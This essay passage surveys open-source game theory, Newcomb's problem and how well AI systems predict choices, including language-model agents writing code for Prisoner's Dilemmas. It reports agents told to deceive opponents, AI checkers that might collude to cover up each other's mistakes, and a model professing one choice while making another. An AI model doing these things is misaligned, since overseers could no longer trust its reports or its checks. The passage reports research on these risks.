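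A more flexible program is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Nobody can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system never proves anything false.

It is less obvious what happens when two copies of DupocBot meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks like an endless regress. In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell showed that they cooperate if the maximum length is large enough. The reasoning is roughly:

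1. If there is a short enough proof that both programs cooperate, both will find it and cooperate.
2. The proof system can itself prove that step 1 is true.
3. According to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can prove the statement itself.
4. So there is a proof that both programs cooperate. They find it and do so.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets out this theory in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AI agents wrote most of the code. The researchers also solved an open problem about how DupocBot plays against its opposite, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other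 and every proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must do opposite things when they meet. No program can exploit DupocBot by defecting while it cooperates, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

A proof about a program comes closer to infallible foreknowledge than a forecast from past behavior can. But it does not rule out a hardware fault or an opponent who secretly runs a different program.

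### Seeing only part of a program

AI systems often know only a little about each other, such as which company made them. Duclaux and colleagues modeled this with eight programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program received a signal about which of the eight it was facing, and transparency was the share of its uncertainty that the signal removed. A program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would choose to cooperate with.

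When programs had to be at least 80% confident, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that needed to be only 50% confident could cooperate fully at 14% or 7% transparency, depending on the type of signal. Programs that had to be certain needed complete transparency.

The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs, but Duclaux and colleagues also proved a general result. If each player can change how their program acts without changing the information the other program receives, and players do not randomize, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect. A traveler whose face looked the same whether or not he was going to pay would have a similar problem, and nothing else the driver learned about him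 would help.

More transparency is not always desirable. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about AI systems assigned to check each other's work. If these systems cooperate, they may cover up each other's mistakes, so limiting what they can learn about each other may be safer.

### AI agents that write the programs

Formal proofs are hard to find for realistic programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests using language models as approximate interpreters, which infer what an opponent's code will do without proving it. This is more practical but loses DupocBot's guarantee, because someone can write code that misleads the model.

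In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models read such code. They asked the models whether each of 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and still 84% with the names in the code scrambled. Newer models can probably do better. However, predicting how a program treats a constant cooperator is easier than predicting how it will respond to a program that is also trying to predict it.

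The researchers then had AI agents write programs, inspect their opponents' previous code and revise their own. They told some agents simply to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, although some of their programs seemed designed mainly to mislead. After the first round, programs read their opponents' code much less and relied more on their past behavior.

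Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the more successful types spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the plain payoff maximizers always took over. Evidently, agents that can read each other's code will not necessarily cooperate.

### Can God bind himself?

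The Bible describes God as making binding promises. He promises Noah that he will never again destroy the earth with a flood. The Letter to the Hebrews explains that when God made a promise to Abraham, he swore by himself because there was nobody greater to swear by. For the same reason, nobody could enforce the promise.

Pittard's *Evil and God's Toxin Puzzle* argues that God may face a problem like Kavka's. One explanation of why God allows evil is that he wants people to be truly responsible for preventing it. Suppose Lola notices a rotten plank in a bridge that a boy, Cyril, will cross. She is responsible for his safety only if God would let him fall if she didn't report it. But once she has failed to report it, there is nothing to gain by letting Cyril fall, so a good God would save him, which means Lola was never truly responsible.

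The usual ways of committing may not work for God. Odysseus could have his crew tie him up, but it is hard to see how an omnipotent being could make its own will ineffective. Pittard also doubts that a promise would be enough, because no good person would hold God to a promise that now did only harm. Gauthier's later view does not help either, because God would have to let Cyril fall only when the plan had failed to achieve its purpose. That makes letting him fall more like carrying out a failed threat than paying the traveler's debt.

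Pittard's preferred answer is that God faces many such choices. By not intervening now, God settles that he would not intervene in similar cases, so people in those cases are responsible. This reasoning can hold under evidential decision theory but not under standard causal decision theory, because a rational God would make the same choice in later cases whatever he did in this one.

Pittard rejects the causal theory because of another example. Two people in separate rooms will each win $1 million if at least one of them presses a button that gives a mild shock. Pressing seems clearly rational. But if each is certain that the other is rational and will therefore press, then under the causal theory neither has a reason to press.

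His answer does not cover a choice that God knows to be the last of its kind, because God would then have no later cases to protect and would intervene. Pittard suggests that several choices might be tied for last, or that God might not know which one is last.

The comparison with human promises fails because no one has to read God's intentions. The driver has to judge whether the traveler will pay, and DupocBot has to find a proof that the other program will cooperate. Lola does not need to know God's intentions, because her responsibility depends on what God would actually do. People who rely on God's promises also cannot check them in advance the way one program can check another. They trust him because they believe he is perfectly good, whereas the traveler needs to be trustworthy only because the driver can tell who will pay and who won't.

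## How well can AI systems predict choices, and how do people and AI agents respond?

The expected-value argument for taking one box holds whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Other strategies require much higher accuracy: driving straight at a forecaster in Chicken was worthwhile only above about 98%, and refusing blackmail only above 99.9%. Researchers have measured how well AI systems forecast choices, but mostly in tasks quite different from Newcomb's problem.

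Forecasting what share of a group will do something is easier than forecasting what one member will do. If exactly 60% of voters will back a proposal, a forecaster that knows this has predicted the group perfectly. But unless it can tell the voters apart, it can be right about only 60% of them.

AI systems already forecast some groups quite well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares real answers to opinion surveys with answers simulated without interviews or records of individuals. Changing only about 5% to 6% of the answers would make the two sets match.

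### The next choice in an experiment

Centaur is an AI model of human choices built on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. Binz, Akata and colleagues trained it on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They held back a tenth of the participants for testing. In one common type of task, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and Centaur forecasts the next choice from the participant's choices and winnings so far.

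The researchers scored each forecast by how much probability it gave to the choice the person actually made. Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialist models from psychology and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Tossing a coin between two options would score 0.69. In terms of probability, Centaur typically put about 64% on the actual choice, the specialist models 57% and Llama 56%. This is not the same as being right 64% of the time. (By coincidence, Binz and colleagues also report 64% accuracy, but only for one game in which Centaur had to predict people's strategies.)

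The comparison is slightly unfair to the specialist models because it used a single version of each for everyone, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately.

A more serious limitation is that Centaur relies on the person's earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a task in which the better of two slot machines becomes the worse one halfway through. A rule that repeats the participant's last choice predicts most rounds correctly, but if it played the game, it would tend to stay with the same machine. When the researchers had Centaur play by itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. Binz and colleagues had found more humanlike play in similar tests, and the two teams disagree about one task that both tried.

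Newcomb's predictor usually can't rely on a series of earlier choices between the same boxes, so Centaur's scores probably overstate how well it would forecast a single unfamiliar decision.

### Simulating a particular person

Another approach is to give a language model a detailed portrait of someone and ask it to answer as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI interviewer to talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys. The latest version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

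| Method of forecasting | Answers forecast correctly |
|---|---|
| Guess at random | 35% |
| Always give the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Use the person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| Use the interview | 69.4% |
| Use the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Ask the person again two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographic details were hardly more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual. Interviews and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency. A smaller model that the researchers trained on other participants' answers to the same questions did slightly better, at 75.2%.

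The participants also played five economic games for real money, including a Prisoner's Dilemma. The portraits did not help predict their choices in these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the most information were off by 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulated players' choices tended to be closer than real people's to the choice that earns the most. These games are more like Newcomb's problem than the survey questions are, so the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to build a real predictor this way.

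Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found even less evidence that simulations capture individuals. They ran 19 new studies to test simulations of people who had each answered more than 500 questions. The simulations scored 74.8% for accuracy, compared with 73.4% for a model given no information about the person. Random answers scored 62.9%, because the measure gives credit for answers close to the person's own on the scale. The correlation between people's answers and their simulations' answers was only about 0.20. Even the forecasts of group averages were rough, about as informative as asking ten people.

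*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires. A model can have a low average error just by staying close to typical answers, without predicting any particular person's. But Park and colleagues show that richer information can overcome this. Their simulations based on demographic details matched a generic answer more often than the person's own, but those that used interviews and surveys matched the person's answer 73% of the time and the generic answer 64% of the time.

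### Forecasting what an AI system will do

One might expect AI systems to be good at predicting themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with 12 models and nine sets of behavioral tests. In one test, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back, and how this varied between school and university subjects. They then compared these rates with several kinds of forecast. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts tracked the rates perfectly, and 0 that they did not track them at all:

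| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, given the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

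The best forecast used data about other models without consulting the model itself, like a predictor that uses data about other people. Both methods work poorly when individuals differ. The correlation between forecast and actual behavior was 0.89 for cheating on tasks, where models behave alike, but slightly below zero on a test of whether agents break policies, where they differ. When the researchers trained a model on records of its own behavior, its forecasts of that behavior could improve, but the training also changed the behavior, so the forecasts partly described what the model used to do.

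Earlier work was more optimistic about self-knowledge. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models could. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that this could instead be because models are better at predicting systems similar to them, and every model is most similar to itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that, in the tests it examines, a simple classifier that sees only the input does as well as the model.

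A predictor with access to a model's internal activity can work more like a brain scan. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier to predict from this activity whether a model would use a software tool. The classifier could sometimes predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Altering the activity they had identified reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, so this early activity seems to influence the choice.

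Reading a model's answer in advance does not work equally well for every model. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports much weaker early signals of the answer on most tests in GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Its answer may largely take shape during the reasoning. If so, a predictor would have to run the reasoning to learn the answer, which would make it more like a predictor that runs a copy of the model.

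### From an accuracy score to a choice of boxes

Most of the percentages above are higher than 50.05%, but this does not mean that an agent facing one of these systems should take one box. The expected-value argument needs to know how often the predictor is right about one-boxers and how often it is right about two-boxers. Call these rates a and b. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000a on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − b). One-boxing is better if:

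a + b > 1.001

A predictor that makes the same forecast for everyone may have a high overall score, but its accuracy rates for one-boxers and two-boxers add up to exactly 1. A predictor that is right about only 55% of each group may have a lower overall score, but its rates add up to 1.1, and one-boxing then pays $99,000 more on average. A predictor's improvement over always guessing the most common choice is therefore more informative than its overall score.

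The agent also has to apply the rates to herself, and, as in the tickle defense, knowing her own inclinations may make her choice weaker evidence. Neal quotes a challenge to those who think Newcomb's problem undermines the usual evidential approach. They must describe a complete case and explain how a rational person could come to have the probabilities the problem needs. A score for predicting survey answers or slot-machine choices does not meet that challenge.

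Even if one did, a causal decision theorist would take both boxes unless she might be a simulation, because all the systems described here rely on earlier facts, which her choice cannot change.

### People who think an AI has predicted them

*AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,305 participants in total, on how people choose when they believe an AI has forecast their choice. In the basic task, Box A always held $1. The researchers told participants that an AI had put $3 in Box B if it predicted they would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted they would take both. Participants knew that the contents could no longer change, but the researchers did not tell them how accurate the AI was.

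In the first study, 41 of 100 participants took only Box B. A comparison group of 100 played for the same prizes, but a random picker wheel decided what was in Box B. In that group, 26 took only Box B.

The second study had 601 participants and found a larger difference. One box was taken by 15.3% of people when a random generator filled the box and by 45.0% when an AI supposedly did. Another group first chatted with an AI, which asked about a recent expensive purchase and their attitude to risk. The researchers had instructed it to make people feel "understood" and to end by saying that it knew what they would do next. The chat made no significant difference, and 42.0% of this group took one box. Across the first two studies, the odds of taking one box were 3.39 times as high with the AI as with the random generator.

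The third study used three imaginary situations:

- **A job interview.** A company has already decided whether to hire you, based on a prediction of whether you will interview elsewhere. Do you accept another company's interview?
- **A phone plan.** Your provider has already given discounts to customers it expects to use little data. Do you claim a free data coupon?
- **Freelance work.** A platform has already given priority for a well-paid task to people it expects to apply for that task alone. Do you also apply for a badly paid one?

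The 303 participants gave up the extra benefit in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when nobody had. People therefore seem able to respond this way without believing that AI has any special power.

### Five rounds with the same forecast

In the fourth study, 201 people played the box game five times and learned the AI's forecast after each round. They did not know in advance that the AI would always forecast one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the other half.

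When the forecast was always one-boxing, the share of people who took one box stayed about the same. One-boxers had little reason to change, since they received $3 each time and the forecast always looked correct. When the forecast was always two-boxing, one-boxers received nothing, and their share fell from about half to 30.6%. The AI's forecasts never changed, but its apparent accuracy rose from 48.5% to 69.3% because people who had received nothing learned to take both boxes.

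Naito and Shirado emphasize that 30.6% was still twice the share in the second study's random groups. Some participants evidently kept acting as if the AI could predict them after repeated evidence that it could not. But four rounds of feedback may not have been enough for everyone, and the people in the random groups played only once.

### What explains the one-boxing?

The second study also measured beliefs about free will and determinism, but these did not predict how people chose when they thought an AI had forecast their choice. This fits the distinction between asking whether an agent is free and asking what she should do. But it is one exploratory result from about 300 people, and the study could have missed a weak relationship. People who knew more about AI were more likely to take one box, as were those who liked taking risks.

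On average, participants thought the AI would predict their choice correctly about 62% of the time. That accuracy would be more than enough to favor one-boxing with the usual prizes, but the prizes here were much closer in size. If the AI is right with probability p, taking one box is worth an expected 3p dollars and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − p), so one-boxing is better only if p is above two-thirds. At 62%, one-boxing is worth $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14, so even an evidential decision theorist with the average belief should have taken both boxes.

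One-boxers' ratings of the AI's accuracy were also not significantly higher than two-boxers'. Naito and Shirado therefore suggest that people differ in how closely they connect what they expect to do with what they then do. Someone who thinks the AI has predicted her intention may feel that her act has to match it, which Naito and Shirado call "predictive binding". A mathematical model that includes predictive binding fitted the choices only slightly better than the next-best model. The probability that an AI strengthens the connection between expectation and action was 82.6%, which is inconclusive.

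### Did the one-boxers lose money?

No AI predicted anything in these experiments. In the first study, for example, the program always forecast one-boxing. The experiments therefore measure how people respond when they believe a machine has predicted their choice. They provide no evidence about whether one-boxing pays against a machine that can predict choices.

The claim that one-boxing reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9% assumes that the forecast is unrelated to what the person chooses. Across the first two studies, 42.9% of people who faced the AI took one box. If the AI always forecasts one-boxing, each of them gives up $1 out of $4, which reduces the group's earnings by 10.7%. If it always forecasts two-boxing, each gives up the only dollar available, which reduces the group's earnings by 42.9%.

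One-boxers would average $2.70 and two-boxers $1.30 if the predictor correctly forecast the choices of 90% of each group. A causal decision theorist would still say that each one-boxer gave up a dollar. Naito and Shirado do not treat one-boxing as irrational.

### Earlier experiments and the effect of wording

In Shafir and Tversky's 1992 experiment with a supposed forecasting program, 65% of participants took one box. The researchers called this "quasi-magical thinking": people act as if they could influence the outcome, even though they don't believe they can. The students who kept their arms in cold water to get a sign of a healthy heart behaved similarly.

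Naito and Shirado found less one-boxing, but they offered prizes that gave people less reason to take one box and did not tell them that the AI was accurate. Neither experiment involved a real forecast. The newer study's comparison groups are a clear improvement because they show that some people take one box even when a random device has filled it.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* shows how much the presentation matters. Two experiments used a machine that had made two million predictions without an error. In the first, 84.8% of 99 participants gave up $1,000 in the hope of having received $1 million. In the second, only 33.7% of 92 did. The second experiment added a sentence explaining that the machine collected its information beforehand. It also asked comprehension questions about cases in which the machine was wrong, and recruited people through a different website.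 The researchers suspect that the questions mattered most, because they drew attention to the fact that the money was already there or not. (Both experiments excluded about 70% of the original participants, mostly for failing such checks, so neither percentage is a good estimate for the public.)

The researchers also asked people which choice they would prefer to learn they had made if they woke up unable to remember it. Causal decision theorists say they would be glad to learn that they had taken one box, because it would mean they were almost certainly rich. But in the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken the $1,000. Most of them apparently did not distinguish between a choice that is good news and a choice that has good effects, as causal decision theorists do.

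### What language models say they would do

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. It includes 130 questions about attitudes, whose answers can favor evidential decision theory, causal decision theory, both or neither. The researchers found that more capable language models tended to favor evidential decision theory. Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

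In mid-2025, the blogger jacktlab informally surveyed nine models for *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, asking whether they would take one box or two. All nine chose one box, though one at first declined to answer. Philosophers are much more divided. In a 2020 survey, 31% favored one box and 39% favored two. Among specialists in decision theory, 20% favored one box and 73% favored two. The models may have learned their answer from online forums where one-boxing is popular, or it may result from how companies train them.

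Researchers asked two more recent models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 100 times each which decision theory is correct. Both chose functional decision theory every time.

Such answers are weak evidence about what a model would do when something is at stake. jacktlab points out that an agent facing a mediocre predictor might gain by praising one-boxing and then taking both boxes. A model may also sincerely mispredict its own choice. The models in Blandfort and Pawar's study were poor at forecasting their own behavior, though the study did not include Newcomb's problem.

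### How they play against a similar agent

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) studied choices instead of opinions. They had nine language models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%. If two players reason alike, each one's choice is evidence about the other's, just as a choice in Newcomb's problem is evidence about what was predicted.

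With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the researchers gave a similarity score, six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often with the reasoning that it could not influence the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout.

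The models that cooperated mostly explained their choice as the best way to increase their own payoff, not as concern for the other player. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. That still leaves open what the other player does otherwise. With the dollar payoffs used earlier ($2 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection, $3 and nothing otherwise) and a probability s of matching, there are two natural assumptions:

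- **Otherwise, the other player does the opposite.** Cooperating is worth 2s and defecting 3 − 2s, so cooperating is better above 75%.
- **Otherwise, the other player defects.** Cooperating is worth 2s and defecting 1, so cooperating is better above 50%.

Most models made the second assumption, though a few answers used the first.

This looks like evidential reasoning, but some of the behavior is hard to defend under any theory. Three models cooperated even when the researchers told them only that a score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise. When models read the other player's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they systematically rated it as high, so they may cooperate with an opponent that only sounds similar.

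### Training that rewards defection

Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that scores well, can also change the model's views about decision theory. In August 2026, researchers tested this by having Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 model play a Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of itself. Each copy scored 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 2 points and the other lost 1.

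For each version of the game, the researchers collected 16 answers and scored each against the other 15. They then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average. Suppose 12 of the 16 cooperate:

- Each cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and averages 0.47 points.
- Each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and averages 1.6 points.
- The average for the whole group is 0.75 points.

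Training therefore favors the defectors, even though a group would average 1 point if all its members cooperated and 0 if all defected.

The training changed the model's stated views as well as its moves. When the researchers asked which decision theory was correct, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential to the causal side, and two moved the other way. Kimi also agreed 18 times out of 20 that cooperating with a copy was irrational, compared with 0 out of 20 before training.

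The researchers designed these games to produce the effect with little compute, and AI companies are unlikely to train on anything so direct. The researchers do not know how large the effect would be in ordinary training with several agents, or whether other training would cancel it out. But the experiment shows that the way a developer assigns rewards can produce a preference for causal decision theory without anyone arguing for it.

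### What a learner settles on

The same reasoning shows what a simple learning agent would do in repeated Newcomb problems. Suppose it takes one box with probability x and gradually shifts toward whichever act has been paying more. What it learns depends on what the predictor forecasts:

| What the predictor forecasts | Which act pays more | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| The act itself, with better than 50.05% accuracy | One box | To take one box |
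| Only the odds, so it fills the box with probability x | Both boxes, by $1,000 | To take both boxes |

In the second row, the agent's average winnings fall toward $1,000 as it learns, because the predictor fills the box less and less often. Yet on any given round, taking both boxes pays more. An agent that compared whole policies instead of single acts would avoid this decline, because its average winnings, $1,000,000x + $1,000(1 − x), are highest when it always takes one box.

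An agent can end up in either row without holding any decision theory. Kimi's training resembles the second row, since it compared single answers while the mix of opponents stayed fixed. A developer who wanted the agent to learn one-boxing could reward whole policies or make the forecast vary with each act.
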